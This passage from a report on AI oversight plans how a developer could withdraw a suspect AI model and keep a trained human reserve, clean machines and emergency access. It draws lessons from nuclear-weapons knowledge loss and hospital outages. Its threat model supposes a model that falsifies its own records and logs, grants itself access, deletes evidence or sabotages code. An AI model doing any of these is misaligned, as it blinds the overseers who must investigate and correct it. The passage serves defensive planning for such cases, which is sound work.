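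| Rotation | Best source of investigators who know current code | Strong once people have clean machines | Can keep essential runs going if every model is lost |
| Small share of everyone's time | Enough to stop runs safely, too shallow to find the fault | Useful in the first hours | Good for short outages |
| Outside reserve | Independent check before the model returns | Useful for security work, slow on the company's own code | Weak, since outsiders may lose the same models |

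Rotation is probably the best choice for a developer that wants only one arrangement, because the people who investigate a suspect model must know the code it has recently changed. Two or three permanent members could maintain the group's tools and separate machines. Other staff would need only a short lesson on stopping runs, and an outside body under contract could review the decision to restore the model. A small developer with 20 researchers can't rotate 50 people, so it would have to rely more on outsiders and a fallback model.

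The rotation needs several people for each essential task. If each person has a one-in-five chance of being away, two people will both be away 4% of the time, and three people will all be away less than 1% of the time. The risk is higher when absences share a cause, such as a public holiday or a competitor hiring a whole team.

### Whether records can replace people

Keeping good records would be much cheaper than any of these arrangements. A developer could write down how everything works, let its staff use agents all year, and give them the instructions when it withdrew a model.

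Whether this would work depends on how much of the staff's knowledge is tacit, because better documentation can capture only what people are able to write down.

#### Copying the first atomic bombs

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) examined the importance of tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons, one of the most thoroughly documented technologies. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, they argued that if design stopped and nobody passed the skill to a new generation, the weapons would in an important but qualified sense become uninvented. Anyone who later wanted them would have to do something closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

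Early attempts at copying support this. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, as well as strong physicists and Stalin's full backing. It still took four years to build its own bomb, slightly longer than the original project. *Knowing Machines*, a later book by MacKenzie that includes the study, reports that the head of the Soviet design team asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. The team had to repeat the American calculations and experiments, and had the most trouble with engineering and production.

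When Britain set out to copy the atomic bomb, it had documents and people who had worked on the original. More than 20 members of its wartime mission had been at Los Alamos, and some of them wrote a manual from memory that they hoped would spare Britain most of the work. They could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but none of them had seen every part of the project, and their knowledge of working with plutonium was "sketchy". In 1944, planners had expected a British atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff, including those working on reactors. By 1952, the programme had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them on weapons. Copying the bomb took five years, and the final design differed from the original.

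The need to build a plutonium industry also delayed both countries, and British government departments were slow to release skilled staff. All the first tests outside the United States also seem to have succeeded, including those of countries whose designers had little or no contact with an earlier team. MacKenzie accepts that this counts against a strong version of the argument. Capable people can recreate lost knowledge, but this seems to take years, which is too long for a developer that has only weeks after withdrawing its models.

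Interviews with American designers may be more relevant to AI research, because much of the designers' knowledge was already in software. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi's 1995 newspaper summary of their work, describes design programs of up to a million lines that ran on the most powerful computers of the time. Designers at both American laboratories insisted that using the programs still required human judgement. The models only approximated what a bomb would do, so designers learned from tests and from senior colleagues when to trust them. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and that number was falling. Designers had an interest in appearing irreplaceable, but the copying attempts make their claim more believable.

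#### Remaking Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which the Navy carries on submarines. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed new Fogbank in 2000 to refurbish the W76, but production had ended by the early 1990s.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US government's audit office, found that NNSA had kept few records of the process from the 1980s and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The production facilities were also gone, except for a small pilot plant.

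NNSA recognised the danger and had a sensible plan to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant meanwhile, and develop an easier substitute. But the new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. The pilot plant lost its funding after 2003 to programmes with higher priority and got some back only in 2004. NNSA dropped the substitute early on, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. In a review of an earlier warhead programme, NNSA had itself warned that such confidence is often wrong.

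In March 2007, the final batches turned out to have problems. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, which delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year, to September 2008. NNSA began making usable Fogbank in spring 2008, about eight years after deciding to restart production. The failure cost $69 million beyond the original plan: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby, which included keeping its technicians in practice while there were no warheads to assemble.

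The surviving records were misleading as well as incomplete. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises a 2009 Los Alamos article on how staff rebuilt the process from historical records and produced a purer material than before. The old material had worked because of an impurity that the new process removed, so NNSA had to change the process to put the impurity back.

The original makers seem not to have known that the impurity mattered. If so, keeping them employed might have helped with much else, but they could not have passed that fact on. Keeping the old process running would have preserved the impurity whether or not anyone understood it. A developer should therefore store a working copy of its old systems as well as descriptions of them.

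NNSA disputes part of this history. In answers to common questions, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it denies that it forgot the recipe and describes the difficulties as normal for a new plant, though it admits that retirements made the work harder. The Center, a research and advocacy group, argued separately that poor management caused the delay rather than a shortage of expertise. The audit partly supports this, since the year's delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the year's delay to the warhead. But relearning needed that year only because the knowledge had lapsed. The pilot plant is also a warning for anyone running a rotation, because managers cut this small, useful source of practice when other work seemed more urgent.

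#### The fuller records of AI research

AI research should be easier to recover than Fogbank. Developers can store every version of their code, along with the settings and results of every run. They can copy a program exactly, which nobody can do with a chemical process, and test a small change in minutes. Agents may also leave better records than people, because they can log each step, including failed attempts. An engineer who wants to know why a setting was changed months ago may find the discussion in the logs.

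This argument is strong when AI is withdrawn because of an outage or a government order. In those cases, nobody doubts the records, and people need to understand only the parts they must run for a few weeks.

It is weaker when agents wrote the code and nobody has read it. Suppose agents add 50,000 lines a week and a careful reader gets through 300 lines an hour (both figures are invented). Reading a year's additions would take about 8,700 hours, or five weeks for 50 people who did nothing else. Understanding the code would take more than reading it, and a team with 15 working days to finish its urgent jobs couldn't spend them all reading. Few people could use the records in time, even if the records were complete.

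A suspect model will have written many of its own records. Its explanation of a change might be wrong or deliberately false, so investigators would have to check what the code does instead of trusting the note beside it. After a compromise, they might not be able to trust the logs either. They would have to rely more on tacit knowledge as a result.

Training code can also have an equivalent of the Fogbank impurity. A run may succeed because of an accidental setting that nobody knows is important, and an agent tidying the code may remove it. Staff can find such a setting by running the old and new versions side by side, if they still have the old version and enough computing power to run it. This is expensive when the original training run took months.

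Records can therefore reduce the number of people a reserve needs, but they can't replace the last few who have recently used the systems. Weapons laboratories keep both records and experienced people. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes both a research centre that preserves its weapons knowledge and new ways of teaching weapons work. A developer can test its own records by asking an engineer from another team to start a small training job using only those records.

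### What the reserve needs to work with

Even well-practised people can do little if their tools depend on the model they have just switched off. A reserve needs at least four things, which the developer should have in place before a withdrawal.

#### A build system and documentation that work without AI

The build system turns source code into a runnable program. It may call an AI service without most engineers noticing, for example to write tests, choose which tests to run or approve a change. At Anthropic, where Claude reviews changes before they merge, a reserve would need a way for a second person to approve them instead.

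Staff should keep a searchable copy of the documentation, using ordinary keyword search, on machines that the models can't access. They should also write it for people. Agents can use thousands of pages of notes, but an engineer with a failing run needs a short page that explains how to start the job, where it saves its progress and which warnings matter. Outdated drawings cause the same trouble as outdated manuals. One person quoted in the account carried by the Los Alamos Study Group recalled working on weapons from drawings that nobody had updated.

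#### A version of the code that people understand

The reserve needs to understand only a smaller version of the codebase that can load the company's models, run tests on them and train a modest model. This version can be slower than the main code and leave out most features. If it has 20,000 lines, one person can read it in about 67 hours at the rate assumed above.

People should approve every change to the reserve code, and only if they can explain the change without help. It will still drift from the main code, so staff should update it on a fixed schedule and check each time that both versions give the same results on a small job. A difference would reveal a hidden dependency while the agents and their authors' notes were still available. The developer should also keep several dated copies, since investigators may need one from before a suspect model started contributing.

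NNSA similarly benefited from old stock. GAO reports that when NNSA couldn't make a substitute material for another weapon, the B61 bomb, it took the original material from bombs it was dismantling. NNSA was lucky to have those bombs, but a developer can decide what to store.

#### Reserved computing

The isolated cluster for studying a suspect model must have enough memory for the developer's largest model and enough spare capacity to test several saved copies of it. It doesn't need to support a full training run.

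Between withdrawals, only people should run ordinary research on these machines. If AI agents used them every day, a compromise of the main systems could spread to the reserve's machines. The reserve also needs a written right to stop other jobs immediately, because the teams running them will have their own deadlines.

#### Access that doesn't pass through the suspect model

Agents that manage computing jobs may hold passwords, approve requests or create accounts. Withdrawing them could lock people out, but leaving them in place might still let the suspect model give itself access. At least two people should therefore hold emergency accounts that no agent has ever used, protected by physical security keys stored apart from everyday laptops. Those accounts must be able to cancel every agent's access, open the logs and start the separate machines. Members also need one another's phone numbers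 on paper, in case the company's chat system runs on the compromised network.

The head of a reserve must have the authority to use all this. The manager of the W76 programme depended on the new Fogbank plant but didn't control its construction. When construction fell behind, the manager could only raise the problem with headquarters, which GAO found had left it unresolved. The head of a reserve would be in the same position if the infrastructure team controlled the machines and the security team controlled the keys, so the developer should give that person direct authority over both throughout a withdrawal.

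## Rehearsing a withdrawal and carrying one out

A developer may not know whether its reserve works, even after giving it staff, clean machines and a head with authority over both. It can find out by holding AI-off exercises, planned periods in which a team does real work with all AI assistance switched off. Staff can also use these exercises to practise the steps they would follow in a real withdrawal.

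### The 72-hour test

One proposal, written for chemical plants, would require an institution to prove that it could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and at any time. A plant may promise in its safety documents that staff will return to manual control if the AI fails, but this fallback is fake if nobody has practised it. With a real fallback, operators know when to switch the AI off, who may order it and what to do next, and managers have watched them keep the plant within its limits.

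The plant would settle four things in advance:

- Triggers: operators switch the AI off, or let it only give advice, if its data is corrupted, if the plant nears its safety limits, or if something simply looks wrong to them.
- Authority: the operator at the controls may declare an emergency without waiting for the AI team, and the shift supervisor decides how long the AI stays off. Security staff investigate but can't veto an urgent safety decision.
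- Time to safe manual control: the plant sets a target, such as holding a unit steady without AI within 30 minutes, and measures whether staff meet it.
- Return: staff find the cause first. The AI then gives advice for a while, as people keep control and compare its suggestions with their own decisions.

The proposal's worked example is hypothetical, so it illustrates the worry but is not evidence for it. An AI system that has helped run a distillation column for three years starts to make it unstable, and operators switch the system off. They expect to steady the column in 15 to 30 minutes but need much longer, and one junior operator has learned to run it without AI only from training slides.

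### What a research organisation can test in three days

AI researchers can reach a safe state more easily than chemical plant operators, because stopping a training run wastes time and money but doesn't cause an explosion. However, a chemical plant has separate safety systems that shut it down when the pressure gets too high, whatever the AI is doing. A developer without an equivalent depends on people to act quickly. Safe manual control could then mean that the suspect model can't reach any code, passwords or computers, and that every training run is either watched by a named person or stopped with its progress saved.

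Staff can practise both within 72 hours and still have time for a first diagnosis, a short list of likely causes with evidence for each, but they probably can't complete an experiment. Each person has about 24 working hours in three days, and even a small experiment that takes 65 hours of unaided work would occupy one person for more than eight working days. Several people could share the work, but they would still have to wait for results before analysing them. A developer therefore needs a longer exercise, perhaps three weeks, to test whether its staff can do research without AI.

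### Designing an exercise

The design below is for a developer with 1,000 researchers and a rotating reserve of 50. The numbers are illustrative.

#### Scope and length

All 50 members work without AI for 72 hours, covering the nights in shifts. Ten of them then continue for another 12 working days to complete an experiment. The exercise takes about 270 person-days. If each member spent a tenth of their time on unaided work, that would be roughly a quarter of the reserve's total for the year, so the exercise can replace some ordinary practice instead of adding to it.

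The group takes charge of several real training runs that the developer can interrupt without serious loss. Organisers use copies of the most expensive runs to test how staff would stop them. AI monitors stay on throughout because the rest of the company is still using agents. People outside the exercise read the alerts and pass on only those about real danger. An exercise director can end the exercise immediately if real work is at risk.

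#### Tasks drawn at random

Engineers who are not taking part in the exercise write about 30 tasks, divided among securing systems, stopping runs and diagnosing faults. The director draws two of each kind when the exercise begins. Unlike the sample tasks for testing individuals, these tasks depend on each other. For example, nobody can examine the suspect model until someone has started the isolated cluster.

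At least one task should include false information, since a suspect model may have altered its own records. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a German exercise in which organisers tampered with patient monitors used by 20 intensive-care nurses. Only about 60% noticed. A developer could change a log so that a failing run looks healthy, and record whether each team notices before relying on the log.

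#### No warning

A computer picks the starting time from any hour in a three-month period, including nights and weekends, because real withdrawals can begin at awkward times. The US government's order to Anthropic, for instance, arrived on a Friday evening. Only the director and two assistants know the time, though members know that an exercise will happen that quarter. Anyone on leave stays on leave, so the exercise also tests their deputies.

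#### Keeping AI out

The organisers cancel the group's access to every model, block outside AI services on its network, and turn off AI features in code editors, search tools and code review. They then check the logs for any requests that got through. It is harder to stop participants from using AI on personal phones or through helpful colleagues. Organisers can review a sample of screen recordings, ask participants to report lapses without penalty, and have each person explain a piece of their work aloud.

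#### Measures and pass marks

Before the exercise, the organisers give a harmless script the same access as an agent. Every minute, the script tries to read code, start a job and use a password, and its log records when staff cut off each kind of access.

| What the organisers measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Cutting off the model | All of the script's routes closed within 1 hour |
| Making runs safe | Every run watched or stopped within 2 hours |
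| Saving progress | 10 of 10 stopped runs restart correctly |
| First diagnosis | 2 of 3 teams list the planted cause, with evidence, within 72 hours |
| Altered log | 2 of 3 teams notice it before relying on it |
| Complete experiment | A usable result within 15 working days |

The reserve has to pass each measure separately, because a fast diagnosis doesn't make up for leaving the model with a password. Managers should give the pass marks to someone outside the research organisation before the exercise, so that nobody can lower them afterwards. They should also decide in advance what happens if the reserve fails. For example, they might refuse to give agents wider access until the reserve can cut them off within an hour.

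One successful exercise is weak evidence, because even if all three teams find the planted cause, the true success rate for such teams could be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. Ten successes in ten attempts would raise that lower limit to 74%. A developer will need several exercises with tasks of similar difficulty before it can rely on the result.

### How an exercise can mislead

Hospitals rehearse for the loss of their computers, but some of their exercises are easy to pass. In July 2024, Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea simulated an outage for 60 staff, who took seven imaginary patients from registration to payment without a billing error. The hospital normally handles about 3,500 outpatient visits a day. Department heads had chosen the participants, who had all received training beforehand and worked together in one computer room. The network was still running, and backup programs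 were available for prescriptions and patient information. Bae and colleagues present the exercise as a proof of concept. It suggests that the backup programs work for people who are ready to use them, but it is poor evidence that the hospital could cope with a sudden failure.

A real outage can also be too easy to be a good test. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital that switched off its main system for 90 minutes from 2 a.m., after telling every department. The hospital had 1,936 inpatients, but staff had to issue only 22 prescriptions in that time.

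An AI developer can check its own records for signs of similar problems.

| Problem | How it improves the result | Signs in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Staff finish hard work and stop risky runs beforehand | Agent use rises in the days before, and few runs are active at the start |
| Easy tasks | Almost anyone can pass | Nearly everyone finishes well within the baseline time, and new staff do as well as experts |
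| Best people chosen | A few experts stand in for the whole reserve | The names don't match a random draw, and results fall when deputies repeat the tasks |
| Hidden AI use | People seem faster than they are | Unaided times are close to AI-assisted ones, and people can't explain their own solutions |

None of these signs proves that anything went wrong. A well-trained team may finish quickly, so organisers should give it harder tasks before accusing anyone of cheating.

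### Whether rehearsal improves performance

The most direct evidence comes from four Swiss hospital pharmacies that each went through two full-scale disaster simulations at least four months apart. According to *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies*, staff completed 69% of the expected actions the first time and 84% the second. The time needed to gather a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5.

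These are large improvements, but the study had no comparison group, and the scenarios were a road accident and a terrorist attack rather than a loss of computers. After the first simulation, three of the pharmacies wrote a disaster plan and the fourth improved its existing one, which may explain some of the gain. This is still a reason for a developer to hold an exercise, since the first simulation seems to have prompted the planning. The result transfers best to tasks such as gathering people and assigning jobs, and gives less reason to think that two exercises would make anyone better at diagnosing a model.

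A German university hospital came closer to the 72-hour test. *Resilience against IT attacks in hospitals* describes how the hospital's staff spent eight months examining every process that relied on computers and writing paper alternatives where necessary. The pharmacy, laboratory, radiology department and computing centre then rehearsed a 72-hour outage while crisis managers directed the response. Participants rated the exercise 85% for usefulness, but their opinion doesn't show that they would perform better in a real outage. The eight months of preparation may be the more useful figure for a developer, which will probably also need months to find and replace every hidden use of AI.

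Written procedures do little good if staff don't follow them. Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, searched 80,381 safety reports and found 76 that explicitly described a problem during an outage of electronic patient records. In 46% of those, staff had not followed the outage procedures or the hospital had none (Becker's Hospital Review, *5 study insights into patient safety events when EHRs go down*). Only 27.6% indicated that staff had carried out the procedures successfully. Staff file these reports when something goes wrong, so the figures probably make the procedures look worse than they are. The researchers also noted that few healthcare organisations practise their procedures (quoted in Healthcare IT News, *Patient safety jeopardized by EHR downtime, JAMIA says*).

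Rehearsal therefore probably helps, especially in the first hours, but none of these studies compared a hospital's performance in real outages before and after it began rehearsing.

### Carrying out a withdrawal

The steps below are for a withdrawal prompted by suspected misalignment, which requires the most judgement. After a security compromise, staff would follow the same steps but work from clean machines. If they lose access through an outage or a government order, they can skip most of the steps and move to a fallback model.

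#### Who decides

The person on duty for safety or security should be able to suspend a model for 24 hours without anyone else's approval. If a fallback model preserves a third of normal output, the team loses about two-thirds of a day's work to each false alarm. Ten false alarms a year would add up to almost seven days of lost work, which is tolerable but disruptive enough that managers should review the triggers after each false alarm.

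A named executive and the head of the reserve then decide together whether to extend the suspension. If they disagree, the model stays off. Research managers can explain how the suspension is setting back research, but they shouldn't have a veto. Each decision-maker needs a deputy who can be reached at night.

#### What to freeze and which tools to stop

Staff first cancel the model's passwords and disconnect its workspaces from the network, because an agent still running could delete evidence. They should leave those machines on, since turning them off may erase what is in memory. Next, they copy the model's weights, earlier saved versions, logs and notes to storage that nobody can overwrite. They also stop the automatic deletion of old logs and block any agent-written code waiting to merge.

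Staff then switch off every tool that uses the suspect model or a close relative of it. The developer's list of where it uses AI should show the less obvious tools. Staff should also switch off any tool whose model nobody can identify. They also cancel any jobs that agents scheduled for later.

#### What continues

The developer needs a printed priority list that people have agreed on beforehand. Security and the isolated cluster come first, followed by any training run that has a named person to watch it. Staff save the progress of all other runs and then stop them. Most research waits until people have cleared a fallback model, and customer services need a separate decision.

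Researchers who do the daily work should help write this list. ONC, the US government office for health information technology, similarly advises hospitals to include practising clinicians when they plan for the loss of electronic records.

#### Checking the model's past work

Investigators try to work out when the fault began, then sort everything the model has produced since then into work to keep, work to check before anyone uses it, and work to redo. They begin with the code where sabotage would do the most harm. They should also list the decisions that relied on the model's results. If the suspect model ran the safety tests for another model, for example, people need to repeat those tests even if the code looks harmless.

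#### What must be shown before the model returns

The developer should write its conditions for the model's return before it needs them, when nobody is under pressure to restore a particular model. At a minimum:

- Investigators can explain the fault and reproduce it. The behaviour appears when they put the suspected cause back and disappears when they remove it.
- The repaired model passes tests that the repair team has never seen, and the people approving it know how many earlier versions failed.
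- Staff have checked or replaced the model's work in the most sensitive systems.
- Someone who isn't responsible for the research schedule has approved the return in writing.

The model should return in stages. For the first two weeks it could make suggestions without being able to act on them, while people do the same work and compare the results. It would then take on low-risk tasks before regaining its former access. If investigators never find the cause, the model shouldn't get that access back, and the developer will have to keep using an older model or train a replacement. This could be very expensive, so managers should agree to it in advance.

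### A test case: Ireland's health service in 2021

No developer is known to have completely withdrawn AI assistance, but Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), lost nearly all its computing at once. The HSE and the organisations it funds employ more than 130,000 people. Early on May 14, 2021, criminals attacked the HSE with ransomware, which encrypts data until the victim pays. To contain the attack, it switched off all its IT systems.

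PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), the official review, describes how staff lost patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked phones at the same time. Many went back to pen and paper. Runners carried samples and test results, and hospitals tracked beds on whiteboards. More than half of Ireland's hospitals cancelled at least some outpatient appointments.

After a month, the HSE had restored about half of its applications. By September 21, 130 days after the attack, it had recovered every server and 1,075 of 1,087 applications. The attackers had released a decryption key after six days. Without it, recovery would probably have taken considerably longer, and some data might have been lost for good, since the HSE copied its backups to offline tape only from time to time.

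This is much more like a compromise than the withdrawal of one suspect model, which would leave researchers with their computers. Unlike a research organisation, a hospital also can't postpone most of its work. The useful comparison is with how people made decisions, set priorities and worked without their usual tools.

#### Deciding to switch off

The HSE acted quickly once it recognised the attack. Hospitals reported encrypted systems at 2:50 a.m., and national crisis managers met at 8:30, using routines they had developed during the COVID-19 pandemic. But PwC found no evidence that anyone had agreed and documented who could disconnect the national systems. Some hospitals, many of them independently run, complained that the HSE had not considered how much they depended on those systems. A developer should therefore record who may order each shutdown and what it will break.

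The HSE had also failed to investigate earlier warnings. A hospital had passed on alerts two days before, and the antivirus supplier had emailed about unhandled threats the day before. A trigger is useful only if a particular person has to respond to it.

#### Setting priorities

The HSE had no list of which systems to restore first, so staff had to make one during the emergency. In the first week they mainly followed technical priorities, and the HSE didn't formally put the systems needed for patient care first until the eleventh day. Some applications that staff had reported as restored still didn't work because they depended on others that were down. Problems with the login systems delayed one application for more than two weeks.

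The HSE had plenty of experience with storms, strikes and a pandemic, but its plans assumed that its computers would keep working. PwC concluded that handling so many crises had made the HSE overconfident. Research staff who deal with failed training runs every week could become overconfident in the same way if they have always had agents to help.

#### Working without the usual tools

Staff coped best where they already used paper or had rehearsed switching to it. Others had never worked with paper records and risked missing information in the unfamiliar format. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* cites a study of another ransomware attack in which surgical trainees had similar trouble, and senior surgeons had to spend extra effort teaching them manual methods.

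Experience also made a difference in 2016, when an English hospital lost its electronic pathology system for three weeks. Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021), in *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*, interviewed 16 staff. Senior doctors were largely untroubled by the lack of routine blood tests, and several said they had trained before such tests were so common. Junior doctors struggled more, though they pointed out that not all their seniors were as confident as they claimed. With so few interviews, this is only suggestive, but it is a good reason for every exercise to include staff who have always worked with AI. An exercise with only veterans would teach a developer little about how it would manage after they leave.

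#### Planning for weeks

Many at the HSE first expected the disruption to last days or weeks. Managers at the English hospital also underestimated their outage, partly because IT failures were common. Most such failures do end quickly. In a Dutch analysis cited by Bae and colleagues, 92% of the 39 outages that had disrupted emergency care over 20 years ended within hours.

A 72-hour exercise would have covered about 2% of the HSE's recovery. Many of the HSE's improvised methods worked for a short time but weren't suited to a long outage, and staff who were already tired from the pandemic became exhausted. A developer could set a point, such as the end of the third day, when managers must assume the withdrawal will last weeks and arrange shifts, rest and extra help. Outside help takes time to become useful. The HSE spent a lot of time explaining the health service to outside firms, although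 the Irish Defence Forces gave the response a much clearer structure.

#### Cleaning up afterwards

During the outage, staff kept information on paper, in personal email accounts and in WhatsApp messages. One surgeon asked where a patient was, not knowing the operation had already taken place. When the systems returned, people had to enter and reconcile these records, and had still not finished when PwC published its review in December. Researchers working without AI would also produce scattered notes and code changes, so one person should keep a single record of them from the first hour.

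The attackers were inside the network of Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) for 57 days before anyone stopped them. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a report by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, compares this with an average of 207 days, so the HSE found its intruders sooner than the average victim. But its recovery took 130 days, compared with an average of 70.

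A developer that knows when a fault began could save weeks of checking. In the earlier example, 50 people would need five weeks to read a year of agent-written code, but they could read the last 57 days' worth in about four days. Investigators can narrow the search this way only if the developer has kept dated logs that the suspect model couldn't change.
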